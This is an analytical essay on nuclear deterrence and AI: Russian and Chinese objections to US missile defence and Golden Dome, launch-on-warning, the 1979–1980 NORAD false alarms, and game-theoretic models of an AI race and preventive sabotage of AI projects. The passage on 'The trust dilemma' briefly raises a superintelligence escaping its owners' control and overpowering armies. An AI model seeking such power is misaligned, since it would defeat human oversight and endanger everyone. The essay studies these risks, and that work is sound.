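### Putin's weapons of March 2018

In his annual address to parliament on 1 March 2018, Putin presented six weapons, which Cooper reviews in *Russia's Invincible Weapons*. They were the Sarmat heavy intercontinental missile, the Kinzhal air-launched missile, the Avangard glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-powered underwater drone and a laser. Putin argued that New START was reducing the number of American and Russian warheads while the number of American interceptors grew without limit. He warned that this would eventually result in "the complete devaluation" of Russia's nuclear potential, according to the transcript annotated by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*. He said that nobody had listened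 to Russia's earlier warnings and that they should listen now.

Some of the weapons fit this grievance better than others. American interceptors are designed to hit warheads on predictable ballistic paths. Avangard manoeuvres as it glides, the cruise missile flies low and the drone travels underwater, so all three would avoid the interceptors. Sarmat could approach over the South Pole, but it also replaces a Soviet missile that Russia would have had to retire anyway. Kinzhal's range of about 2,000 kilometres suits a regional war. Putin did not explain what the laser was for.

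Putin's history was also one-sided. He claimed that the United States had rejected every Russian proposal, but RFE/RL noted that John Tefft, a former American ambassador, had said in 2016 that the Russians walked out of confidence-building talks. Brookings' *Putin on the Nukes* attributes the speech largely to domestic politics, since Putin had little to offer ordinary Russians and exaggerated the American threat instead. But an election speech would not have required 14 years of weapons tests. Putin probably exploited a worry that his military also felt, much as Fischer thought Soviet leaders had done in 1983.

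### China's objections

Bush addressed his assurance to Russia and did not mention China. Putin's reason for being calm did not apply to China, since he said that Russia and the United States, "unlike other nuclear powers", had long been able to penetrate missile defences. Both presidents spoke to the Chinese leader, Jiang Zemin, about the withdrawal. RFE/RL (2001) reported no official Chinese reaction that day, but China had sharply opposed the plan beforehand. China had benefited from the treaty's limits but was not a party to it, so it had no formal say when they ended.

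The usual American reassurance was that the system might stop dozens of missiles but never hundreds. The Congressional Research Service made this distinction in 2010 to explain why Russia had little to fear. But China then had only a few dozen missiles able to reach the American mainland, so the same claim, even if true, implied that the system might stop a Chinese attack, which was a serious problem for China.

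China did not publish demands as detailed as Russia's speed limit, and often objected jointly with other countries. In 2011 the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China and Russia, condemned the "unilateral and unlimited growth" of missile defences. In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (2026), Lamb and Grego argue that the American withdrawal from the treaty gave both countries a strong incentive to build weapons that evade defences. Zhang likewise concludes that China is expanding its arsenal partly to get through missile defences. But China also feared that an attack could destroy its missiles on the ground, so it would probably have wanted a larger arsenal even if the treaty had survived.

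### Why the promises did not persuade

American officials had a good answer to Russia's complaint. James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, said in 2011 that trying to stop a Russian attack would not work and "would bankrupt us". Arithmetic supports him. New START allowed Russia 1,550 deployed warheads. If an American first strike destroyed 90% of them, 155 would remain. With four interceptors fired at each warhead, America's 44 could engage 11, and at least 144 would land.

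Russia, however, was worried about later systems. In May 2011 it said it knew the shield was not aimed at it but needed legal assurance that this would remain true, according to AFP's *Russia presses US for missile security safeguards* (2011). Medvedev spoke of a threat in "six to eight years' time". Suppose 500 more interceptors became able to stop intercontinental missiles, and all were in the right place. Together with the first 44, they could engage 136 of the 155 warheads, at four interceptors per warhead. At the 55% hit rate that Pimpale gives, about 25 warheads would land. That would still be a catastrophe for the United States, but the defence would have stopped more than four-fifths of Russia's retaliation, and no American promise ruled out building it.

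This future was more plausible than American officials implied. In a November 2020 test, the United States destroyed a simulated intercontinental missile with an SM-3 IIA, an interceptor designed to stop shorter-range missiles.

A president's assurances also hold only until the policy changes. Brookings' *Obama Medvedev and Missile Defense* pointed out in 2011 that Bush had changed Clinton's plans and Obama had changed Bush's, so Russians asked what the next president would do. The Obama administration had no prospect of getting the 67 Senate votes needed for a binding guarantee, so it could offer only political assurances, which in Fearon's terms did little to tie anyone's hands.

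A binding guarantee might not have solved the problem. The ABM Treaty was binding and had no expiry date, yet the United States left it with six months' notice. A new treaty would have made changing policy slower and more embarrassing for the United States, but a Russian planner thinking 20 years ahead would still have had to allow for such a change.

The equipment gave little evidence of its purpose. A radar that can track an Iranian warhead can also track a Russian one, and an interceptor fast enough to catch a long-range Iranian missile might catch a Russian missile too. Dmitry Rogozin, Russia's envoy to NATO, compared NATO to a hunter who invites a bear to hunt rabbits while carrying a rifle of bear-hunting calibre. The proposed speed limit was meant to distinguish defences against Iranian missiles from defences against Russian ones. It would have allowed the interceptors of the day,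 which flew at about 3 kilometres per second, and excluded later ones that would reach 4.5 or more. Jervis's theory implies that such a limit could have eased the dilemma, but the United States wanted the faster interceptors in case Iran built intercontinental missiles.

Moscow also had political reasons to keep the dispute going. Medvedev made his threats in November 2011, just before a parliamentary election, and Russia did not send experts to watch the tests, although a government that wanted reassurance might have. But these reasons do not fully explain Russia's objections, because Moscow specified how many interceptors it would accept and at what speed, which a government interested only in a grievance would have little reason to do.

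Each side had also learned to discount the other's warnings. The Congressional Research Service found that the United States did not restrain its missile defences in the 1990s to keep Russia in START, and that Russia did not carry out its threat to leave. American officials could reasonably conclude that Russian objections were unlikely to lead to action. Putin's complaint that nobody listened suggests that he saw the new weapons as a way to make Russia's objections harder to ignore.

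### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Trump ordered a defence against missile attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", a project later called Golden Dome. Earlier presidents had said they were not trying to stop a large Russian attack. Trump made protection against Russia and China an explicit goal, which confirmed the old Russian fear that a limited system would grow. His order also called for better ways to destroy missiles before launch.

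Russia and China responded on 8 May 2025 with the *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), which called the plan "deeply destabilizing". They accused the United States of completely rejecting the link between offensive and defensive arms, a link that Washington had accepted in the preamble to New START. They described a strategy in which an attacker strikes first and then uses its defences "to repel a radically weakened retaliatory strike", and said this reflected a desire for "overwhelming military superiority" and "absolute strategic security". Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*, reads the statement as accusing Washington of deliberately acquiring a first-strike capability.

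The timing is useful evidence about declared aims because the two governments objected to an order and a goal before they had a design to assess. Trump did not announce his plans for the system until 20 May. But the two governments also had decades of American interceptors, satellites and precision weapons in mind, and much of their statement covered other complaints, such as American missiles based abroad. They repeated their criticism when Xi and Putin met in May 2026, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026).

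Lamb and Grego think Golden Dome could fail as a defence and still make the United States less safe. They see no prospect of an effective shield against long-range missiles for the foreseeable future. But rivals have to plan for what the system might become, and its extremely ambitious objective and budget in the hundreds of billions of dollars give them reason to add warheads now. New START expired in February 2026, so Russia can do this without breaking any legal limit. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) also warns of an arms race that would not bring the promised protection.

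The Pentagon has since described a narrower first stage. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the priority was "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The Pentagon plans to finish this stage by 2028, mainly by connecting existing systems, and a second stage using new technologies would follow by 2035. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests of parts for space-based interceptors, and flight tests will begin in 2027.

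Guetlein's priorities sound closer to Bush's in 2001, which may reassure Russia and China somewhat, but Trump's broader goal remains. Guetlein put the cost at $185 billion over ten years, whereas the Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying out the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty. The Pentagon refused to brief the budget office on its design. If Congress's own analysts cannot find out what the Pentagon is building, Russian and Chinese analysts will struggle to confirm that it is small. They might find Congress more reassuring, since the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated that a further $18 billion was unlikely.

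### From interceptors to AI

In their 2025 statement, Russia and China complained about missiles, interceptors and weapons in space. They mentioned AI only to say that they wanted more cooperation on its military uses. Even so, an American promise not to use AI against their deterrents would face most of the difficulties that made the promises about missile defence fail.

It is easier to make promises about interceptors than about AI systems. Foreign governments can photograph interceptor silos and track tests, and Russia could name limits on the interceptors' speed and number that it said would satisfy it. Nobody has equivalent limits for an AI system that searches satellite images for missile launchers, and Winter-Levy pointed out that a rival might not notice such a system improving. There was also time to negotiate over the SM-3 IIB, which was nine years from deployment when Russia objected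 to it, whereas an AI system might become much more capable between one meeting and the next.

American reassurances about AI would also be harder to believe than those about missile defence. Bush and Obama denied that they wanted an advantage over Russia, and Moscow still doubted them. A president who promised to leave China's deterrent alone would have to explain how that fitted with official calls for military AI dominance. A polite response from Beijing would not show that it believed the promise. China's foreign ministry was courteous about Trump's "super intelligence" in September 2026, but Putin was also courteous about the ABM Treaty in 2001, and Moscow doubted American reassurances anyway.

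Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. It accepts that fast technical change and the role of private companies could make such agreements uncertain and short-lived, but considers these obstacles overstated. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now could stay relevant for years. This argument is more plausible for new weapons and command systems, which need training and new procedures, than for the analysis of intelligence that the United States already collects.

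## How could fear for a deterrent lead to larger arsenals and faster launch?

A government that does not trust a rival's promises has to protect its own deterrent. It can build more weapons or hide them better. It can also prepare to launch sooner, let more people give the order, or build a system that retaliates after the country's leaders are dead. Silos and submarines take years to build, but a leader can shorten a launch procedure or delegate authority almost at once. These quick measures are also the most likely to start a war by accident.

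### Building more weapons and hiding them

More launchers give an attacker more targets. Since 2020 China has built 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles in three desert fields. The silos stand about three kilometres apart, so a single warhead is unlikely to destroy two. To assign two warheads to each silo, American planners would need 640 warheads, about two-fifths of the 1,550 that New START let each country deploy. They would need that many even if most of the silos were empty, unless they knew which ones were empty.

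Building a larger arsenal takes money and fissile material. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads by 2030 but would have to produce more to go far beyond that. Pimpale thinks a larger arsenal would protect a state only for a time, because an attacker with much better AI might eventually be able to counter each new silo for less than it cost to build.

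A larger arsenal also gives crews more chances to make mistakes. In 2007 the US Air Force accidentally moved nuclear-armed cruise missiles from one base to another, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

Dispersal and decoys force an attacker to search a wider area. Decoys are the safest of these measures because they contain nothing that can explode. Dispersing real weapons is riskier, especially for China, which stores nearly all its warheads away from the launchers. In a crisis, special units would have to carry the warheads to the missile brigades by road and rail while a rival was watching for signs of an attack. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that launchers driven faster to avoid tracking would have more accidents. He also thought it would be dangerous for crews to use their radios less to avoid interception, presumably because commanders would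 have more trouble reaching them.

Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, doubts that keeping weapons on the move will protect them for much longer. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026), he compares tracking missiles and submarines to how car insurers use phone apps to tell from someone's driving whether a parent or a teenager is at the wheel. The comparison suggests how AI could combine small pieces of data about a launcher crew. But drivers choose to install the app to get a discount, and an army can order its crews to leave their phones behind.

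### How many minutes remain for a decision

Launch on warning protects missiles that cannot move, but only if leaders decide to launch before the enemy's warheads land. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so leaders cannot undo a mistaken decision.

A land-based missile takes a little under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and China or Russia. China's warning satellites can reportedly detect one within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025). Ground radars detect the warheads later. American radars of the 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning of land-based missiles, and another system gave three to seven minutes' warning of missiles from submarines near the coast.

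Submarines can shorten a missile's flight by firing it on a depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter than the usual arc. Pimpale estimates that such a missile could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. The table is based on the assumptions that satellites would detect this missile as quickly as they would a land-based one, and that the defender needs five minutes to send the order and launch its own missiles.

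| Minutes after the enemy's launch | Intercontinental missile | Submarine missile on a low trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Alert reaches the command centre | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| Ground radar confirms the attack | About 15 | 3–7 |
| Last moment to order a launch | 25 | 5 |
| Warhead lands | 30 | 10 |
| **Time to decide on the satellite alert alone** | About 21 minutes | 1–2 minutes |
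| **Time to decide after radar confirmation** | About 10 minutes | 2 minutes at most, perhaps none |

In practice, leaders would have less time than this, because officers first have to reach them and explain what is happening. In 1979 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, knew that the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

A missile fired from a submarine in the Pacific would leave China's leaders almost no time to decide whether to launch. It would reach Beijing, which is near the coast, sooner than it would reach China's silo fields, which are far inland. An attacker might therefore aim its submarine missiles at the leaders and its land-based missiles at the silos. China could then have time to launch the silo missiles before they were hit, but perhaps nobody left with the authority to order it.

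### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Leaders need time because warning systems can give false alarms. On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack meant for testing appeared on the live display at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes the same warning appearing at four command centres, so it did not look like a local fault. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, although the president was not on board.

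Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the incident to Carter in a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and the bomber and missile headquarters had noticed that the display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles although the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. The officers declared the alarm false in less than six minutes. Brown concluded that the system had worked and told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces.

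Other accounts are more alarming than Brown's. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft, while the Arms Control Association describes a full alert of both forces. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning appeared that an "attack was underway". According to Brown, officers had already dismissed the warning by then. He had an obvious reason to reassure the president, so his account may understate the alarm.

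Brown also told Carter that a new rule on connecting test computers had eliminated the possibility of another such incident. Seven months later, a different fault caused more false alarms at NORAD. Its computers regularly sent other headquarters a count of missiles launched, normally "000". On 3 June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to twos, so the messages reported first 2 and then 200 submarine missiles. Bomber crews started their engines and an airborne command post took off over the Pacific. Again, the sensors showed no missiles. On 6 June the fault recurred and the bomber command again took precautions.

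Brzezinski's best-known story is about one of these alarms. He recalled that his military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, while the Arms Control Association dates them to June 1980. Odom's notes from the time have since raised doubts about whether the calls happened as Brzezinski remembered.

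In both years people caught the error by checking the display against the sensors themselves. A second sensor would have helped less if they had seen only the computer's combined output. The 1979 check took up to six minutes, by Brown's account. That leaves enough time to respond to a missile with a 30-minute flight, but with a submarine missile on a low trajectory, the last moment to order a launch in response could have passed before they finished.

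Brown admitted to Carter in 1980 that another malfunction might someday cause another false alarm, but he trusted "human safeguards" to contain it. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, was less confident. He thought American officers might have sent up their bombers or done worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles or the two countries had been in a crisis. Journalists also warned that Soviet officers might detect the American alert and raise their own. A Pentagon official answered, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do." Three years later, the Soviet system produced the false alarm that Petrov dismissed.

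AI can introduce errors earlier, in the intelligence that makes officers expect an attack. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), based on a CNN investigation, describes a case from spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An American special operations analyst asked a chatbot to analyse the manifest of a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the resulting report claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

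The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* adds that armed Americans were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when an analyst discovered that the report came from AI. One of CNN's sources said it "almost started a war". *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) points out that the chatbot was under direct human supervision. The officers almost certainly had more time to find the mistake than they would have in a missile attack.

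### Delegation and Perimeter

Launch on warning cannot protect a deterrent if the leaders may be dead within ten minutes. A government could respond by authorizing other people to order a launch. Winter-Levy expects some governments to consider this if they fear interference with their command systems. Goldstein and Salib think the United States might do it if AI-guided drones made a president easy to assassinate.

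Delegating launch authority costs very little money, but it increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war. Suppose each officer with launch authority has a 0.1% chance each year of using it by mistake. With 50 officers acting independently, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 5% (1 − 0.999^50). The real chance per officer may be far smaller, but the total risk would still rise with each officer added.

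China seems far from delegating launch authority. Kristensen and colleagues describe six stages of alert. At the fourth, designated base commanders receive authority to launch, but only after a formal order from the Central Military Commission, through which Xi controls the armed forces. Xi has removed many senior officers, including leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles. Kristensen and colleagues therefore think he is unlikely to let the military hold nuclear warheads in normal times.

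The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated launch system, in the 1980s, largely because it feared that an American strike on its leaders would prevent retaliation. Once certain conditions were met, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that the system gave so few people this power and automated so much of the process.

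A leader who trusts a system to retaliate even if he is killed has less reason to launch on warning. But a broken communications link could look the same to that system as a government that had been destroyed. The danger would be greater in a fully automatic system that Goldstein and Salib imagine, which would launch unless it received an encrypted signal at regular intervals. A failed transmitter could then start a war even if no one had attacked. Goldstein and Salib also suggest that a weak state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory. Missile defence could not stop that, but an accidental detonation would be catastrophic for everyone, including the state that built the stockpile.

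### China's early-warning counterstrike

The Pentagon believes that China is trying to develop an "early warning counterstrike", which is similar to launch on warning. The evidence covers most of the equipment and training this would require:

- **Satellites.** China probably launched two more early-warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025, for a likely total of five.
- **Radars.** Several large ground radars can detect warheads thousands of kilometres away and check what the satellites report.
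- **Silos.** The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of its 320 new silos with solid-fuel missiles, which crews can launch quickly.
- **Exercises.** In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as it would have to do in a counterstrike.

According to Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, if the Pentagon is right about the radars, China would confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor, as the United States and Russia do. This would give China some protection against a false alarm like the one Petrov faced, which came from satellites.

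A Chinese exercise in November 2021 suggests how crews might behave when they have very little time to react. The organisers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch from where they were. The Chinese report did not specify whether the missiles were nuclear or conventional.

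Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Korda and his colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists found no sign of widespread missile loading in commercial satellite images of the silo fields, though the Pentagon may have other sources. American intelligence also found that the lids on some silos did not work properly, and blamed corruption. American forecasts have sometimes been far too high. A 1984 Defense Intelligence Agency study projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the total in the low 200s.

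A stronger objection is that the warheads are stored separately from the missiles, and a missile with no warhead cannot retaliate, however early its crew receives the warning. Kristensen and colleagues think that China could be preparing to disperse its missiles and arm them as a crisis grows, so that it could launch quickly if it had to. They do not think the evidence proves that China has formally adopted a more aggressive posture.

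In a report to a nuclear treaty conference in April 2026, China's government wrote that its forces keep a "moderate level of alert" in normal times and would counterattack if the country "suffers a nuclear attack". It did not explain whether missiles already in flight would count as an attack. Launching on warning is compatible with a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first only if the warning is correct, because China would be the first to use them if it launched on a false one.

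### Acting before the threat exists

Pimpale argues that if major powers merely come to believe that AI may weaken their deterrents, they will have reasons to enlarge their arsenals, make decisions faster and rely more on launch on warning. He argues that these steps can begin long before anyone can carry out a disarming strike. Winter-Levy similarly expects states to respond to "fears of technological change" as well as to the changes themselves. He and Lalwani think that most arsenals would probably survive, but that protecting them would be expensive and make accidents more likely.

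This claim is plausible because silos and submarines take years to build. China started building its silo fields in 2020, and five years later the Pentagon thought China had filled only about a third of them. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware much cheaper by the mid-2030s. A government that took his forecast seriously would have to order new silos or submarines before 2035, without proof that he was right. If it waited, or if AI advanced faster than expected, it might have only the quick and dangerous measures left.

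A rough calculation shows how belief could also change launch policy. Suppose China fills all 320 silos with single-warhead missiles and decides not to launch on warning. If its planners think an American attack would destroy 90% of the silos, they can expect 32 missiles to survive. The 44 American interceptors, fired four at a time, could engage 11 of them, so at least 21 warheads would land. China could wait and still retaliate. If the planners think AI has raised the American success rate to 99%, they can expect only about three missiles to survive, and the interceptors could engage them all. Launching on warning would then seem much more necessary, even if the planners were wrong about the AI and the true rate was still 90%.

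China also has mobile missiles and submarines, so even the pessimistic planners would have other means of retaliation. Pimpale and Winter-Levy describe incentives, and there is little public evidence that any government has changed its launch procedures because of AI. China began its silo fields four years before Aschenbrenner published his essay. The best historical support for Pimpale and Winter-Levy's argument is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built because it feared an American strike that never came, although the American missiles were real.

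### Could these measures make war less likely?

The same measures might also restore stability by making a first strike hopeless. An attacker gains little by aiming at silos that will be empty when its warheads arrive, and the United States and Russia have long called their own ability to launch on warning stabilising. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger and more capable arsenal could make Chinese leaders less worried about losing it, and so less likely to overreact in a crisis.

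This reply is convincing for measures that let a government wait, such as hiding mobile missiles in mountain tunnels. Kristensen and colleagues think China's missiles are so widely dispersed that even a large nuclear power could not prevent some retaliation. If so, China would not need to keep missiles on alert in peacetime. Well-hidden submarines and good decoys have the same effect.

The argument is less convincing for launch on warning, which cannot deter an attack without making a false alarm more dangerous. Launch on warning also gives a determined attacker a reason to disable the warning system first. Pimpale thinks hackers are unlikely to take over such a system completely, but that AI which finds software flaws could help them confuse it, delay it or make its operators doubt what they see.

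Even the safer measures can alarm the other side. China may regard 320 silos as protection, but some American officials see them as part of an attempt to match the United States or coerce its allies. In 2022 the US government warned that a larger arsenal could give China new options for military provocation in the region. The highest American projection, 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035, would still be less than half the current American stockpile. If Washington nevertheless responds with more warheads or interceptors, China's planners will have to recalculate how many of their missiles would survive.

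## Do declared aims of supremacy speed up the AI race?

A government that fears what a rival's AI might do to its missiles can harden the missiles, but it can also try to build such an AI first. If a rival's declared aim of supremacy prompts it to do that, the declaration speeds up the development of the capability the government fears.

Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this possibility early, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished an actual race to develop AI from the habit of describing AI development as a race, and thought both could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They finished the paper in November 2017, a few months after China announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. They accepted that talk of a race partly reflected real changes in what governments and companies were doing.

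### A belief that could make itself true

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, calling the race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" in a passage quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of his co-authors. He thinks this account misdescribes what China is doing now but could become true if the United States acts on it and China responds.

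The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe how declared aims of supremacy could speed up the race through the security dilemma. In their account, talk of a race does most of its harm by leading each country to invest more, and every round of spending persuades both that the race is real.

Arbel and Tokson also explain why talk of "winning" might frighten a rival. AI development has no finish line, so a country could win a military AI race for good only by permanently disabling its competitor. American officials may not mean this. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack", a goal about exports. But a military planner in Beijing can't be sure that the Pentagon uses the word that way.

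Arbel and Tokson's best example of one country speeding up another is a product release, not a declaration. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. A working product gave DeepSeek far more information than a speech about future AGI would have.

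Ó hÉigeartaigh's two claims are also hard to reconcile. In 2025 he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". By then, Americans had been talking about an AI race with China for about eight years. If such talk were strongly self-fulfilling, China should already have joined the race. One possible explanation is that prominent American calls to pursue AGI for military dominance began only in 2024. Another is that Chinese leaders did not yet believe AGI was close enough to be worth racing for, in which case the danger is whatever might change their minds.

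### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to build superintelligence is a mistake even if, as supporters of a race believe, it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and states care above all about survival. Rivals might attack before the project was finished, and the winner might lose control of a system able to defeat any army. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own government.

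If a race is that dangerous, both states would rather hold back together than win alone. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for Jervis's stag hunt. Each side holds back only if it expects the other to do the same.

Suppose a state gets these payoffs:

| | The rival restrains itself | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state restrains itself** | 4 | 0 |
| **The state races** | 3 | 2 |

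Let *t* be the probability the state assigns to its rival holding back. The expected payoff is 4*t* for restraint and 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*), or *t* + 2, for racing. Restraint is better only when 4*t* is greater than *t* + 2, so the state must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back.

Declaring an aim of supremacy can directly reduce a rival's trust that the declaring state will show restraint. Suppose a declaration lowers China's confidence in American restraint from 75% to 60%. If China needs more than 60% confidence to hold back, it starts racing, even though it still thinks American restraint is more likely than not.

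A declaration can also change how much China thinks winning is worth. If American officials and company heads keep repeating that the winner will dominate, Chinese leaders may come to believe them. Suppose they now assign a payoff of 5 to winning alone. Racing then has an expected payoff of 3*t* + 2, which is greater than the 4*t* from not racing for every possible value of *t*, so China would race even if it were certain that the United States would not.

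Declarations may also make falling behind look worse, as Aschenbrenner's plan does by offering China terms only once it could no longer refuse them. If the payoff for holding back while a rival races is −2 instead of 0, the required trust that the rival will also hold back rises to 80%.

The danger of losing control of AI can make restraint easier. Suppose that if one or both states race, this risk lowers both states' payoffs by 1. The payoff for mutual restraint stays the same, so the trust required falls to 50%. If the risk lowers payoffs by 3, restraint becomes possible again even when winning alone would otherwise be worth 5.

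| What the state believes | Trust it needs before it will hold back |
|---|---|
| Winning alone pays 3 | More than 67% |
| Winning alone pays 3.5 | More than 80% |
| Winning alone pays 5 | No level is enough |
| Winning alone pays 3, but falling behind pays −2 | More than 80% |
| Winning alone pays 3, but any race costs both states 1 | More than 50% |
| Winning alone pays 5, but any race costs both states 3 | More than 50% |

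The conclusion depends heavily on payoffs that Katzke and Futerman invented: 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint against a racer. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a state that sees just over an 11% chance of its rival also showing restraint, and few speeches would reduce trust below that level.

At the other extreme, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Winning alone has a payoff of 4 and mutual restraint a payoff of 3, and each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They reject this model, partly because it treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. They argue that racing makes the rival more likely to race, while cooperation or carefully designed deterrence can make it less likely to.

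The economist Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains why danger might not stop a race that has already begun. Tan models two players who are both racing and must decide when to deploy AGI. A disaster would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. The same happens in the example above once trust falls to zero. If both states would lose 5 in a disaster, a state that is certain its rival is racing gets −3 by racing and −5 by holding back, so it races even though it expects a net loss.

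Tan's result depends on the winner taking nearly everything, which Arbel and Tokson doubt because AI methods spread so quickly. But it suggests that declarations matter most while each state still thinks the other might hold back, when a speech can push them into racing. Once both are sure they are in a race, further speeches and safety warnings change little.

### Sabotage and preventive attack

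A state that expects to lose a race might try to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage already constrains the leading AI powers. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a new model and escalate to missile strikes on data centres.

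Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would have reason to act whether a state's AI project went well or badly, because a state that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone, and one that kept control could threaten its rivals' survival. They warn that the "mere pursuit" of a breakthrough could tempt rivals to strike while they still can. As precedents they cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials who considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack in either case, so the precedents show that governments consider preventive war more readily than they start one.

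Alexandr Wang, one of the three authors, had recently encouraged the kind of bid they warn against. In January 2025, when he ran the AI company Scale AI, he bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

Katzke and Futerman see a similar danger, writing that supporters of an American project give China and Russia "clear reason to be worried" and citing Amodei's call for military superiority. They think a rival might risk a limited attack, hoping the war would stay limited. A rival may also be able to keep up without attacking, by stealing the leader's models. Unless the United States secures its models, it pays for research that China also gets, but securing them gives China more reason to attack.

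Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the MAIM argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is to hold, given the ones before it:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- China will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

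The product of these figures is about 25%. They are one researcher's judgement, but they show where a declaration might matter. If American talk of supremacy raised the first figure from 70% to 90%, the product would rise to about 32%.

Delaney doubts that China would attack, mainly because it would fear retaliation. China might also expect to catch up soon after the Americans, in which case an attack would prevent little. And the United States could build more computing power so gradually that no single step seemed worth a war. That gradual growth might make declared aims more important, because a Chinese government looking for a reason to act could find one in an open bid for dominance more easily than in any single data centre. Delaney also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attempt sabotage, since Russia has little chance of keeping up in AI.

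Researchers at RAND have studied preventive attack in more detail. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do. Even if AGI could never disarm a nuclear power, a state might attack because it feared that a rival was about to acquire that ability. He also points out that sabotage, hacking or assassination could be hard to trace, which makes a threat to retaliate less effective.

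In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on this point. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

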